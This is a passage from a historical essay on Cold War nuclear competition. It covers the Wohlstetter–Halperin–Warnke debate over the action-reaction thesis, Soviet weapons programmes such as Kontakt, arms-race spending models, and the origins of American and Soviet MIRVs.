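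His examples suggest that a government considering a counter-buildup will compare its cost with what it would gain, so a leverage weapon that is expensive to offset may discourage a response, while one that is cheap to offset invites it. He also speculated that Soviet leaders might have built past the American total because they expected Washington not to match them. If so, American restraint encouraged the buildup, but he offered no Soviet evidence for this.

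### The replies in *Foreign Policy*

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, who headed the Federation of American Scientists, accused Wohlstetter of attacking a straw man. They wrote that no serious analyst believed the United States "invariably" overestimated Soviet forces. Wohlstetter had quoted a sentence containing that word without naming its author, and they could find only a similar sentence by the physicist Herbert York that did not use the word. Two years later Wohlstetter produced a list of quotations, including one from Stone, who had written in 1969 that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat".

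Their argument about evidence was much stronger. Wohlstetter had counted launchers and bombers, but the danger from a missile force also depends on how many warheads each missile carries and how accurate they are. The Pentagon had overestimated how soon Soviet missiles would have MIRVs. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the Soviet Union might have them by mid-1971, but it was still only testing them in 1974. Halperin and Stone added that the Pentagon had planned for a Soviet missile defence around major cities by the early 1970s, but only Moscow got one. They also pointed out that the Pentagon had justified the light American ABM system by predicting Chinese ICBMs in the 1970s, but by 1974 it expected only 20 to 30 of them before the end of the decade.

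Officials had used these forecasts to justify two of the most disputed American programmes, MIRVs and missile defence, which makes the forecasts at least as relevant to the action-reaction thesis as the number of Soviet bombers. The evidence for the American half of the thesis is therefore mixed. The Pentagon underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, but it overestimated several of the Soviet weapons that it used to justify new ones of its own.

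Halperin and Stone also doubted that secret forecasts governed the political argument. An official who wants a new weapon can release the alarming parts of the evidence and keep the rest classified, so an estimate can be modest inside the Pentagon and frightening in the newspapers. They remarked that Wohlstetter's own article relied on selective declassification, since the Pentagon had released the numbers of vehicles but nothing on their quality. Wohlstetter could answer that the posture statements were more than private opinion because they went to Congress in support of actual budgets.

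Paul Nitze, who sided with Wohlstetter, also complicated the matter. He recalled an American forecast from the early 1960s of about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviet Union had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. Nitze said the forecast had some basis, because the Soviet Union had designed and tested a system, Griffon, against both aircraft and missiles. According to him, Soviet planners faced with American MIRVs decided that Griffon could not cope with so many warheads and concentrated on stopping aircraft.

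If Nitze was right, the American weapon offset a defence that the Soviet Union had not yet built, and the Soviet Union abandoned that defence without a treaty. That would be a clear case of an expensive threat discouraging a response. But Nitze was writing from memory and gave no Soviet source for the reasons behind the decision. Besides abandoning the defence, the Soviet Union responded to American MIRVs with new missiles.

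The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had invented the phrase "missile gap", defended worst-case planning outright. By his account, about 30 percent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960. He argued that doing nothing was like accepting a 30 percent chance of national destruction, when people insure their houses against much smaller risks. McNamara had described the same caution, but Alsop did not share his worry that Soviet planners would respond by building more weapons of their own.

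Paul Warnke published the best-known reply, "Apes on a Treadmill", in the spring of 1975. His grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke 2019) that Paul Warnke did not dispute Wohlstetter's scholarship but argued that competing for nuclear advantage was senseless. He thought the two countries were "jogging in tandem on a treadmill to nowhere", each copying the other, and that a numerical lead had no military or political use. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programmes and see whether the Soviet Union would also hold back. If it did, Washington could take further steps.

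Wohlstetter complained in 1976 that Warnke had written of "steadily increasing billions" after reading an article full of charts showing the strategic budget falling. Wohlstetter was right about the budget, and his figures also raise a difficulty for Warnke's proposal. American strategic spending had fallen for over a decade and the number of American ICBMs had levelled off, while the Soviet Union kept building and overtook it. If restraint were easily matched, one might have expected the Soviet Union to show some. But the United States was putting MIRVs on its missiles during the later part of that period, so Soviet planners had little reason to think it was holding back, and neither man could point to a clean test of restraint.

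### The Soviet half of the loop

McNamara's thesis describes a loop in which planners on each side build against a forecast of the other's forces. Wohlstetter checked the American forecasts thoroughly, and his budget figures give some evidence of what the United States did next. He had no comparable record for Moscow, which did not publish posture statements, and he did not claim to show what Soviet planners expected or why they chose the forces they did.

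An American official who proposes a weapon as a bargaining chip most needs to know how Soviet leaders will respond to it. American forecasts of Soviet forces bear on that question only indirectly, and they can support more than one answer. A chapter on military estimates in CIA's *Watching the Bear* criticises American estimates because, with rare exceptions, they did not consider that Soviet programmes might be partly reactions to American ones. Forecasters who ignore this possibility will miss any missiles that the Soviet Union builds because of an American build-up.

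So the underestimates of the 1960s may be a sign of a Soviet reaction. The Kennedy administration expanded the American missile force from 1961, and the number of Soviet ICBMs rose sharply in 1966 and 1967. The delay was roughly the time it takes to develop and build a new missile. This timing fits McNamara's suspicion that the American expansion had affected Soviet plans, but it would fit equally well if the Soviet government had always meant to catch up and only then had the means. Wohlstetter's figures rule out a tight spiral in which both sides speed up together, but they don't show which of these two explanations is right.

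Wohlstetter hoped that American forecasters would not "swing now from understatement to the opposite extreme", but by later accounts they did. *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, the CIA's April 1989 review of its own record, reportedly found that the estimates from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. These errors concerned how quickly new systems would replace old ones more than the number of launchers, which the SALT agreements now limited. They resemble the mistake about MIRVs that Halperin and Stone had pointed out.

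Over thirty years, American intelligence erred in both directions. It expected too many Soviet ICBMs in the late 1950s, too few in the 1960s, and then faster modernisation than occurred. This agrees with Wohlstetter's own modest view that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and sometimes get it right. It also means that the years 1962 to 1972 are no better a guide to American forecasting habits than the missile gap was.

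It also affects how anyone can identify a Soviet reaction. The American forecasts of the time are not a reliable baseline for what the Soviet Union would have built anyway, because the gap between them and the ICBMs it built in the 1960s could reflect a reaction to American weapons, a plan that the forecasters had misread, or some of each.

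## How can a reaction be told apart from a programme that was coming anyway?

American forecasts cannot serve as a baseline, so the evidence has to come from the Soviet programmes themselves. Anyone who suspects that a Soviet weapon was a reaction can ask four questions about it.

- **Timing:** did development begin after the American move?
- **Documents:** do papers written inside the Soviet government give the American move as the reason?
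- **Design:** does the weapon copy the American one, or counter it?
- **Size and pace:** did the Soviet government order more of the weapon, or want it sooner, than it had before the American move?

Each of these tests can mislead. A programme that began late may have been waiting for the technology, and one that began early may have been a reaction to an American weapon that Soviet planners expected. An official who wants money has a reason to mention the enemy whatever his motives are. Engineers working with the same physics sometimes arrive at similar designs, and a programme can speed up because a new rocket is ready to carry the weapon. But a weapon that passes all four tests is hard to explain as anything but a reaction, and one Soviet programme comes close to passing them all.

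### Kontakt, an anti-satellite weapon

In the early 1980s the United States was developing a rocket for F-15 fighters to launch at satellites. The Air Force tested it on 21 January 1984 and again on 13 November, without aiming at a satellite either time. On 27 November the Soviet leadership approved a programme called Kontakt, a rocket for modified MiG-31 fighters to launch at satellites up to 600 kilometres above the earth. Pavel Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructed this from trade magazines and the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

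Two weeks is very little time to think of a weapon, win over the ministries and draft a decree, so someone had probably prepared the proposal before the November test. It could still have been a reaction, because the American programme was no secret and *Aviation Week* had reported the January test within days. The November test may have settled an argument that had been going on for months. But the decision may also have been due in November anyway, so the two-week gap is weaker evidence of a reaction than it seems.

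Soviet policy before the tests is better evidence. In August 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and announced that it would stop testing its anti-satellite weapons. The offer was partly self-serving, since the Soviet Union already had such a weapon in service and the United States was still developing one. But Moscow was trying to prevent competition in these weapons, and fifteen months later it approved a new one.

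The documents also point to the American weapon as the cause. According to Podvig, the Soviet defence industry argued for Kontakt by saying that the country had to develop systems like those of the United States, an argument that had worked before. It did not present Kontakt as an answer to SDI, although Reagan had announced SDI the year before and other anti-satellite projects later used that justification. This makes the stated reason more believable. In July 1985, by contrast, the ministry in charge of rockets grouped almost the whole Soviet space programme, including the Mir space station, with its anti-SDI projects, probably to secure the funding. Such a label is therefore weak evidence that a project was a reaction to SDI.

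Kontakt's design is the strongest evidence that it was a reaction to the American weapon. The Soviet Union had fielded a ground-launched anti-satellite system since the early 1970s, and engineers were already working on an improved version. A design bureau following its usual practice would have continued developing that system. Kontakt did a similar job from a fighter aircraft, as the American weapon did. It was a symmetric response that would have let the Soviet Union attack American satellites but would not have protected Soviet satellites from an F-15.

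Size and pace are easy to judge at the start, because Kontakt seems to have been a new programme with no earlier schedule for the American tests to speed up. Soviet engineers reportedly tested some parts in 1985 and expected flight tests in 1989, but the interceptor never got that far. The United States gave up its F-15 weapon in 1988, yet Podvig found that Kontakt was still active in 1990, though people doubted its prospects. He thinks it most likely ended soon after the Soviet Union broke up. So the American weapon apparently prompted Kontakt, but Kontakt continued after that weapon was cancelled. An adversary's reaction to a weapon built as a bargaining chip may therefore continue after the weapon is traded away.

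### Services, design bureaus and inertia

Few Soviet programmes are so clearly documented. In the 1970s and early 1980s, outsiders rarely knew who had asked for a Soviet weapon or why, and a number of scholars suspected that the United States had little to do with it. In their view, armed services want to keep their roles, design bureaus want the next contract and factories need work, so each weapon gets a successor whatever the adversary does.

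Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, supplied much of the theory. In a 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, he explained government decisions as the product of organisational routines and bargaining among officials. He later applied this approach to weapons, arguing that the armed services and their branches do much to shape them and that the adversary's forces are only one influence among several.

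Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, concluded that the Soviet threat had not determined the basic features of President Carter's plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. The figure of 200 was a compromise between the Air Force and Senator Thomas McIntyre. But McIntyre objected to a larger force because it would too obviously threaten a first strike against Soviet silos. A domestic bargain can therefore be one way a government takes account of its adversary.

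Gray's main argument was that Soviet planners could not easily start and stop programmes in response to American news, because the economy ran on five-year plans and they wanted full employment, including in design bureaus and missile factories. A major weapon also took about ten years to reach the field, and for much of that time an adversary might have nothing definite to counter. His example was the Soviet General Staff, which could hardly plan against the MX between 1980 and 1982 while the Americans were still arguing about where to put it. American spending surged after shocks such as the invasion of South Korea and then slackened, while Soviet spending under Leonid Brezhnev grew by roughly 4 percent a year, about as fast as the Soviet economy.

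He thought that a large rise in total American spending would eventually raise Soviet spending, and that Soviet forces would adapt their tactics and equipment to particular American weapons. But he doubted that one major programme provoked another. Most of the argument about bargaining chips concerns this last kind of reaction, since a weapon built for leverage is usually a single large programme.

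Gray admitted that he had almost no direct evidence of why the Soviet Union built particular weapons. Like his opponents, he had to infer the motives from the weapons themselves. He complained that American officials did the same with more confidence. In 1980 the CIA had reportedly estimated that the Soviet Union might respond to the MX plan with well over 20,000 ICBM warheads. Gray said this figure was based on American strategic logic and no Soviet evidence.

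Kontakt only partly fits his account. It was a new weapon that seems to have been developed in response to a particular American one, something he thought rarely happened. But it was a small programme, and it progressed slowly after 1984, much as he would have predicted.

Matthew Evangelista took the bureaucratic approach further in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) by comparing how the two countries came up with new kinds of weapons, mainly tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. He argued that innovation in the United States usually came from below. Scientists and officers thought of a weapon, gathered support for it, and then pointed to a Soviet threat to get it funded. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and rigid organisation stifled such initiative, so a new kind of weapon usually needed a push from the top leaders, who often gave it because they had seen what the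 Americans were doing.

If Evangelista was right, inertia and reaction can both explain Soviet weapons programmes. A system that discouraged new ideas could keep producing familiar weapons for domestic reasons and still depend on foreign examples for unfamiliar ones. His comparison also affects how useful documents are as evidence of a reaction. A Soviet memorandum about an American weapon is more likely to record what got a programme approved than an American memorandum about a Soviet threat, which may date from long after the weapon's supporters had begun work. But Soviet designers knew that citing American weapons helped win approval, and they had every reason to do it.

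The most thorough attempt to compare the two sides is a Pentagon history of the strategic competition. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger commissioned it in 1974 from Ernest May, a Harvard historian, John Steinbruner, a political scientist then at Yale, and Thomas Wolfe of the Rand Corporation. According to the National Security Archive, they tried to determine how far each government was imitating the other, acting defensively, or acting "enterprisingly". They had access to highly classified American files and commissioned chronologies, supporting studies and interviews with former officials, but for the Soviet side they relied partly on American intelligence. They finished the top-secret history, which runs to more than a thousand pages, in March 1981, and the Pentagon has since released it with cuts.

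May and his colleagues concluded that neither country had developed its strategic forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other, and found "complex patterns of mutual influence" instead. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote this as evidence against the action-reaction thesis. It is evidence against a strict version, in which reaction is immediate and nothing else matters, but McNamara's version was looser. The same passage also rejects sweeping claims about "inexorable Soviet designs" and the momentum of technology, so it doesn't support the view that the Soviet Union was simply carrying out a plan either. On the early Cold War, May and his colleagues came close to agreeing with McNamara about American planners, whose talk of the Soviet threat often reflected fear of what the Soviet Union might do more than evidence of what it was doing.

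### Did the two budgets move together?

People without access to Soviet files could still compare budgets. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, made the best-known remark on the subject: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Trachtenberg and colleagues trace it to a 1979 House Budget Committee hearing, and many of the former officials they interviewed repeated it.

Brown (1979) wrote in *Department of Defense Annual Report Fiscal Year 1980* that when American budgets rose, Soviet ones rose too, and when American budgets fell, "their defense budgets have increased again". He described Soviet developments as having been "substantially insensitive" to changes in American and allied programmes for more than a decade. The steady Soviet build-up was one of his main reasons for requesting more money.

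The written version has qualifications that the slogan leaves out. Brown thought that bureaucratic inertia, fear of neighbours such as China, and a wish to gain influence through military power all played a part. He noted that Soviet defence spending had grown in step with the Soviet economy and that as much as a quarter of Soviet ground and tactical air forces stood on the Chinese border. Some of the growth must also have gone to repair the cuts that Nikita Khrushchev had made before 1964. Brown saw no historical evidence that the Soviet Union would match American restraint, but he made an exception for specific and verifiable arms control agreements. In his view, then, Soviet leaders who ignored an American cut might still accept a limit in exchange for one. This distinction matters for bargaining chips, although Brown had an interest in drawing it because he was defending the nearly finished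 SALT II agreement.

His observation shows that American cuts did not make Soviet spending fall, but it leaves open whether American spending made a difference. For example, American programmes might have raised the Soviet budget's growth from 3 percent a year to 5 percent, and the budget would have risen every year in either case.

Several political scientists tried to measure that difference by estimating reaction terms like those in Richardson's equations. The usual method is to take yearly figures for both countries and test whether American arms help predict the next change in Soviet arms, after allowing for existing Soviet arms. If they do, l is above zero and the Soviet Union appears to react. The same test with the countries reversed gives k.

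Jacek Kugler and A.F.K. Organski, with Daniel Fox, found little sign of a race in a 1980 article for *International Security*. Using estimates of nuclear effort, they concluded that each country's effort followed its own earlier effort and did not depend on its rival's. Gray cited them when he complained that people applied the pejorative associations of "arms race" to the two countries without evidence.

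John Williams and Michael McGinnis reached a different conclusion in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 1988. They assumed that each government makes sensible forecasts of the other's spending and adjusts to them in advance. American planners then learn nothing from last year's Soviet budget that they have not already allowed for, and the usual test finds no reaction even if both governments are reacting all the time. Williams and McGinnis argued that American and Soviet military spending fitted this pattern. This kind of reaction is much closer to what McNamara described, but it is harder to test, because two governments that adjust in advance will tend to change their budgets at the same time, as will two governments that react separately to the same crisis.

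There are more basic reasons to be cautious about such results, whichever way they come out. Two countries that ignore each other can still arm in parallel, as Richardson's equations showed. If one budget starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year, and another starts at 80 and grows by 4 percent, the correlation between them over twenty years is above 0.99. Careful researchers therefore study year-to-year changes, which removes the shared trend. But this also removes much of the evidence of slow reactions, and most reactions are slow if weapons take ten years to develop.

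Spending figures are just as ambiguous when the two budgets move in opposite directions. Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, quoted by Trachtenberg and colleagues, estimated in 1969 that Soviet spending on strategic forces had climbed to between $16 and $18 billion a year, while American spending had fallen to $8 or $9 billion. He thought the Soviet rise could be a reaction only if it was a reaction to the American decline. An equation fitted to these figures would have a negative reaction term, which could mean that Soviet leaders saw a chance to get ahead, or that they were following their own plans and the American decline was a coincidence.

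The Soviet figures are also American estimates. Analysts worked out what it would have cost the United States to duplicate the Soviet effort. Brown reported that the effort had grown by more than 3 percent a year by that measure, and by 4 to 5 percent in roubles. He put the Soviet lead over American spending at between 25 and 45 percent. With this much uncertainty, a reaction of a percentage point or two could easily go undetected. The method can also make the two budgets appear linked when they are not. Unless the analyst corrects for it, a pay rise for American soldiers increases the estimated cost of the Soviet army, so the two budgets rise together even if the Soviet effort has not changed.

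Even perfect figures for total spending would not show a reaction funded by cutting other weapons, like the American shift from bombers to missiles. Kontakt was far too small to noticeably change the Soviet total. So a study that finds no reaction in the budgets has not ruled out reactions in the weapons. If it does find one, the two budgets may have been rising independently.

### The 2021 study by the National Institute for Public Policy

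The National Institute for Public Policy, the Virginia research group that published Gray's essay, took a different approach in a 2021 study. Trachtenberg and colleagues examined the main changes in American nuclear policy since the late 1960s, looked for the reasons behind each, and interviewed former officials. The institute favours modernising the American nuclear arsenal, and they wrote partly to answer critics of the current programme. In February 2026 the institute republished Gray's *Understanding the Arms Race* with a tribute to him by Keith Payne, who co-wrote the 2021 study.

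They accept that the two countries influenced each other's forces but reject the claim that the United States led an action-reaction race. The historical cases also lend some support to their finding about American restraint, because an argument for restraint needs at least one clear example of it working.

But their conclusions go further than their evidence. They report American actions that led to Soviet inaction and American inaction that led to Soviet action, and both are reactions. One of their interviewees, the former Pentagon official Franklin Miller, called it a "completely false premise that the Russians react to us", which is hard to reconcile with those findings. His example, that the Soviet Union did not follow when the United States reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, shows only that one act of restraint went unmatched.

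The study also focuses heavily on whether the United States moved first, which matters for assigning blame for the arms race. But an official deciding whether to build a weapon as leverage needs to know how the adversary will respond, and a weapon can provoke a response whoever began the rivalry. The interviews help little here because American officials, though good witnesses to their own government's decisions, are poor witnesses to Soviet motives.

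Their best evidence on the Soviet side comes from a 1995 study for the Pentagon by John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull, who drew on interviews with former Soviet officials. Hines and his colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union did respond to American technical advances, but that a defence industry in need of stable production mainly determined the size of its build-up. This is more useful than a verdict for or against the action-reaction thesis, because it explains the kind of weapon separately from the quantity. It matches Evangelista's account of where new Soviet weapons came from and Gray's account of why the factories kept going.

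### When the American move changes only the schedule

Many programmes pass some of the four tests and fail others. Skif, a Soviet laser spacecraft that dated from 1976, got an earlier deadline after SDI. The S-550, a short-range missile defence for important military sites, grew out of the S-225, a project that Soviet engineers had begun in the early 1960s and abandoned in the early 1980s. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership included the S-550 in a large research package that was partly a response to SDI, with flight tests planned for 1990 and deployment for 1992. Podvig suspects that work on the S-550 had started before the package and says that the decision gave it an extra boost.

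Neither the timing nor the design of the S-550 suggests that it was a reaction to SDI. It grew out of a project twenty years older than SDI. Like that project, it was meant to stop warheads near the ground, and it would have done nothing to defeat an American defence in space. But the leadership approved it as part of the package, and it seems to have gained money and a firmer schedule, so it is fair to conclude that SDI helped to revive an old idea.

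Knowing the earlier plan makes it possible to measure how much of a buildup was a reaction. Suppose the Soviet Union planned to field 200 of some missile in 1980, but after an American move it fielded 300 in 1977. The reaction is 100 extra missiles and a three-year speedup. Critics who blame the American weapon for all 300 overstate its effect, and defenders who say the missile was coming anyway ignore a third of the force.

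The difference also limits what the United States can get for its weapon in a trade. If it offers to cancel the weapon, the Soviet Union may be willing to give up the 100 extra missiles, although by then it will have a factory set up to make them. It wanted the other 200 for separate reasons, which cancelling the weapon would not remove. To get any of those 200, American negotiators would have to offer something the Soviet Union valued more than a return to its old plan.

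## Did American multiple-warhead missiles lead the Soviet Union to build its own?

The Soviet Union put its first MIRVed missiles into service in 1974, four years after the United States. In between, the two governments signed an agreement limiting strategic weapons, but it left MIRVs out. American officials said they needed MIRVs to get through Soviet missile defences, and some also valued them as a bargaining chip. But the United States kept MIRVs rather than trading them away after a treaty limited those defences, mostly because it wanted to be able to hit more targets.

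### Why the United States wanted more warheads

According to Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history of SALT drawn from American archives, Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965 and the Soviet Union started building the ABM system around Moscow in the summer of 1966. These dates count against the usual explanation, which Kieninger accepts, that the United States developed MIRVs in response to the Moscow system.

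Milton Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* traces the programme to 1961 and 1962, when planners working out targets for the new Minuteman II force found they had more targets than missiles. In 1968, Senator Mansfield asked John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, whether MIRVs were the American response to the Moscow system. "Not entirely," Foster answered, and he explained the shortage of missiles. Splitting a missile's payload let planners cover the same targets with fewer missiles, and they found afterwards that it would also work against a defence. Laird gave senators a similar answer in March 1969, saying that Congress had been paying for MIRV research before the United States knew about the Moscow system. His testimony is easier to believe because he rejected a more comfortable explanation offered by the senator questioning him.

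The Pentagon's orders also suggest that it wanted MIRVs partly to hit military targets. In March 1964 it authorised the Mark 12, a small warhead for both Minuteman and the Navy's Polaris missile. In November it told the Navy to give its next missile, later called Poseidon, both MIRVs and better guidance. Overwhelming a city's defences takes many warheads, but they don't have to be especially accurate. Accuracy matters for hitting silos and other hardened military targets.

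Paul Nitze told Congress in 1967 that ten 50-kiloton warheads, the load Leitenberg takes a Poseidon to have carried, would destroy ten times as many airfields and other unprotected targets as a single ten-megaton warhead, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos. Yet the ten small warheads have less than a third of the large one's equivalent megatonnage, the measure of destructive power Wohlstetter preferred (about 1.4 against 4.6). They destroy more airfields because one small warhead is enough for each.

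According to Leitenberg, MIRVs helped McNamara argue that missile defence was futile and refuse the Joint Chiefs' requests for many more ICBMs, since each missile could now cover several targets. Kieninger, by contrast, describes McNamara as an opponent of the programme. The two accounts may concern different years, because by January 1968 McNamara was warning Johnson that accurate MIRVs on the Soviet Union's heavy SS-9 missile could destroy the Minutemen in their silos.

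Soviet defences still played some part. The physicist Richard Garwin, who later advised Kissinger on nuclear weapons, said that McNamara wanted MIRVs because the Soviet Union might one day build an ABM system. That would be a reaction to an expected weapon, as in McNamara's own thesis. Garwin said that the military simply wanted to destroy more targets. The Joint Chiefs had at first preferred one large warhead, however, and civilian officials such as Harold Brown reportedly had to persuade them. The ABM Treaty of 1972 made it possible to tell these motives apart, because it limited the Soviet Union to 200 interceptors, far too few to stop the American force. The United States went on deploying MIRVs. Garwin recalled, "We did not really consider giving them up."

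### How bargaining became a reason

*Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) reports that supporters at one time or another described MIRVs as a cheap way to cover more Soviet targets, a hedge against Soviet ABMs, an argument in the American debate over ABMs, and a bargaining chip in SALT. The last cannot have been one of the original reasons, because Johnson authorised the programme almost two years before he proposed the talks.

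By May 1969, with talks approaching, Kissinger was using a version of the bargaining argument. He advised Nixon against suspending MIRV tests because a suspension "would tie your hand on strategic arms questions". Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the SALT delegation, wanted to trade a halt to MIRV testing for a halt to Soviet missile building. That November he argued that it was the only thing the Soviet Union might accept as a fair exchange. But Nixon had told Kissinger in October that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

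The White House had strong reasons to keep its MIRVs. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Kissinger later called MIRVs "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers". Laird wrote in 1985 that they were a fairly cheap way to modernise the force when much of Congress was hostile to defence spending. Krepon's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) dismisses the bargaining argument as "risible", partly because neither government traded away its bargaining chips during SALT. That is too sweeping, since Safeguard's defenders credit it with the ABM Treaty, but it is true of MIRVs, which the White House did not want to trade.

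### The proposals of 1969 and 1970

A ban on MIRVs had to come before either side had tested them thoroughly, because after that the other side could never be sure they had not been deployed. Satellites and radar could detect a flight test in which one missile released several warheads, but a missile with three small warheads looks the same from outside as a missile with one large one. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official whose testimony Potter quotes, told the Senate that to tell them apart, inspectors would have to look inside the nose of the missile, or at least use something like X-rays at close range.

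The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968. Johnson's instructions for the arms talks with the Soviet Union left open the possibility of a MIRV ban, and the American diplomat Raymond Garthoff believed that Johnson would have proposed one. But the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia later that month, and the talks did not begin. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVed Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the next year.

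Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, asked Nixon in April 1969 to propose a joint halt to MIRV testing, and 45 members of Congress issued a similar warning in June. The Senate later voted 72 to 6 for a Brooke resolution calling for a suspension of the deployment of offensive and defensive weapons. Inside the administration, Smith proposed that the two countries "stop where we are", with no MIRVs, no ABMs and no more missile launchers. His agency projected that 400 Soviet SS-9s could deliver 3,200 accurate warheads against the Minuteman force by 1978. The Soviet Union put MIRVs on the SS-9's successor instead, but the projected total was close to the number of ICBM warheads the Soviets actually had by then.

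Two of Kissinger's staff came to support Smith's proposal, and Laird at first agreed that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, though he changed his mind by September. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to present the proposal, and when exploratory talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, neither delegation raised MIRVs.

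In April 1970 each side finally made an offer:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each government's proposal would have banned the work the other side most needed to do. The United States had nearly finished testing MIRVs, so under its own proposal it could have built and stored them, ready to use if the agreement broke down. The Soviet Union had tested none, and without tests it could never have had a weapon it knew would work. The Soviet proposal would have stopped American production while Soviet engineers tested until they caught up. With no inspectors, the United States would also have had to take the Soviet Union's word that it wasn't building or deploying MIRVs.

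Kieninger concludes that Kissinger chose terms that would satisfy Congress and that the Soviet Union was certain to refuse. Kissinger's memoirs support this reading. He wrote that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". In an earlier essay, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Krepon writes that the Americans also demanded inspections of anti-aircraft missiles, limits on upgrading them, and the dismantling of early-warning radars. John McCloy, who chaired the government's advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon that the United States could verify a ban without on-site inspections, so the administration knew it could make an easier offer.

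The Soviet offer may have been no more serious. It would have been hard to verify, and it allowed the tests that the Soviet Union needed. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled Kissinger teasing him that it was clever to suggest banning something only the United States had. Krepon thinks that hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs and were glad to avoid a ban.

After the United States finished its main tests in the summer of 1970, a ban on flight tests alone would have left only the Americans with a proven weapon, so the Soviet Union had no reason to accept such a ban. The freeze the two governments signed in May 1972 limited missile launchers but not warheads. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones. Kissinger told senators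 that the lead would last for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The United States did keep its lead in total warheads for those five years, but the Soviet Union caught up in ICBM warheads by the mid-1970s.

### The "small civil war"

Soviet leaders had decided to build MIRVs by the time of the April 1970 proposals. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reconstructed the programme from Kataev's papers, interviews with former officials and the official histories of Soviet design bureaus. The programme grew out of a bitter dispute in the late 1960s and early 1970s known as the "small civil war".

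Soviet leaders disagreed about what to do with the missiles they had built in the 1960s. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,200 ICBMs, mostly light SS-11s in silos that could withstand a pressure of only 30 pounds per square inch. An American attack would have destroyed nearly all of them, so the force was useful mainly for striking first. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, wanted to keep it because simple missiles were cheap and he thought a large number of them would deter the United States well enough. His opponents, backed by Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, wanted missiles that could survive an attack and then retaliate. In July 1969 the leadership sided with Grechko's opponents.

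MIRVs are useful for that purpose even if a country has no plan to attack the other side's silos. Suppose that the Soviet Union has 200 heavy missiles and expects to lose 90 percent of them in an American attack. If each missile carries one warhead, the 20 survivors can hit 20 targets. If each carries eight, they can hit 160. Strengthening the silos would let more missiles survive, and adding warheads makes each survivor count for more. The Soviet Union did both, with three new missiles:

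| American name | Soviet name | Warheads | Development began | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-17 | MR UR-100 | 4 | 1970 | 1975 |
| SS-18 | R-36M | 8 | 1969 | 1974 |
| SS-19 | UR-100N | 6 | 1970 | 1975 |

By 1978–79 the Soviet Union had almost 500 multiple-warhead ICBMs of these types, carrying more than 3,000 warheads. Its plan, which dated from the small civil war, was to reach 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and stay there. Planners later swapped some missiles for others, but Podvig found that the overall number did not change. His table of the missiles in service in 1985 adds up to roughly 6,450 warheads, within the range set more than a decade earlier. American intelligence had expected about 10,000 by 1988.

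### Copying, survival and contracts

The three missiles give a mixed result on the four tests for a reaction. The timing fits, since development began after the first American flight test. An American table that Leitenberg reproduces dates the start of SS-19 design to 1966, before that test, but Podvig's date of 1970 comes from Soviet documents and is probably better evidence of when serious work began. Both dates are later than Johnson's decision. Leitenberg also notes that in the early 1960s Soviet engineers released a second vehicle, bound for Venus, from an orbiting satellite. The technique was related to MIRVs, but no Soviet MIRV programme followed. The Soviet Union seems to have had some of the necessary technology years before it wanted MIRVs, and the American programme may have helped to create that demand.

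The documents offer less support, since none that Podvig describes gives American MIRVs as the reason for the Soviet ones. But he was investigating whether the Soviet Union wanted a first-strike force, so he had less reason to look for what inspired its MIRVs. The Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin do see a link, in a chapter of the Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*. According to South Asian Voices' *Review of "The Impact of MIRVs and Counterforce Targeting"*, they argue that the American push for MIRVs, itself an answer to the early Soviet ABM programme, put pressure on the Soviet Union to build its own. The reviewer found this compelling but wanted independent research into why the Soviet Union developed and deployed MIRVs.

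The Soviet design was a symmetric response in that both countries put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. But there are few other ways to do this, and the Soviet Union was already developing missiles with several warheads that could not be aimed separately. The two countries' purposes also seem to have differed. American planners wanted to hit more targets and ordered better guidance along with the warheads, while the first Soviet MIRVs were too inaccurate to be much of a threat to silos.

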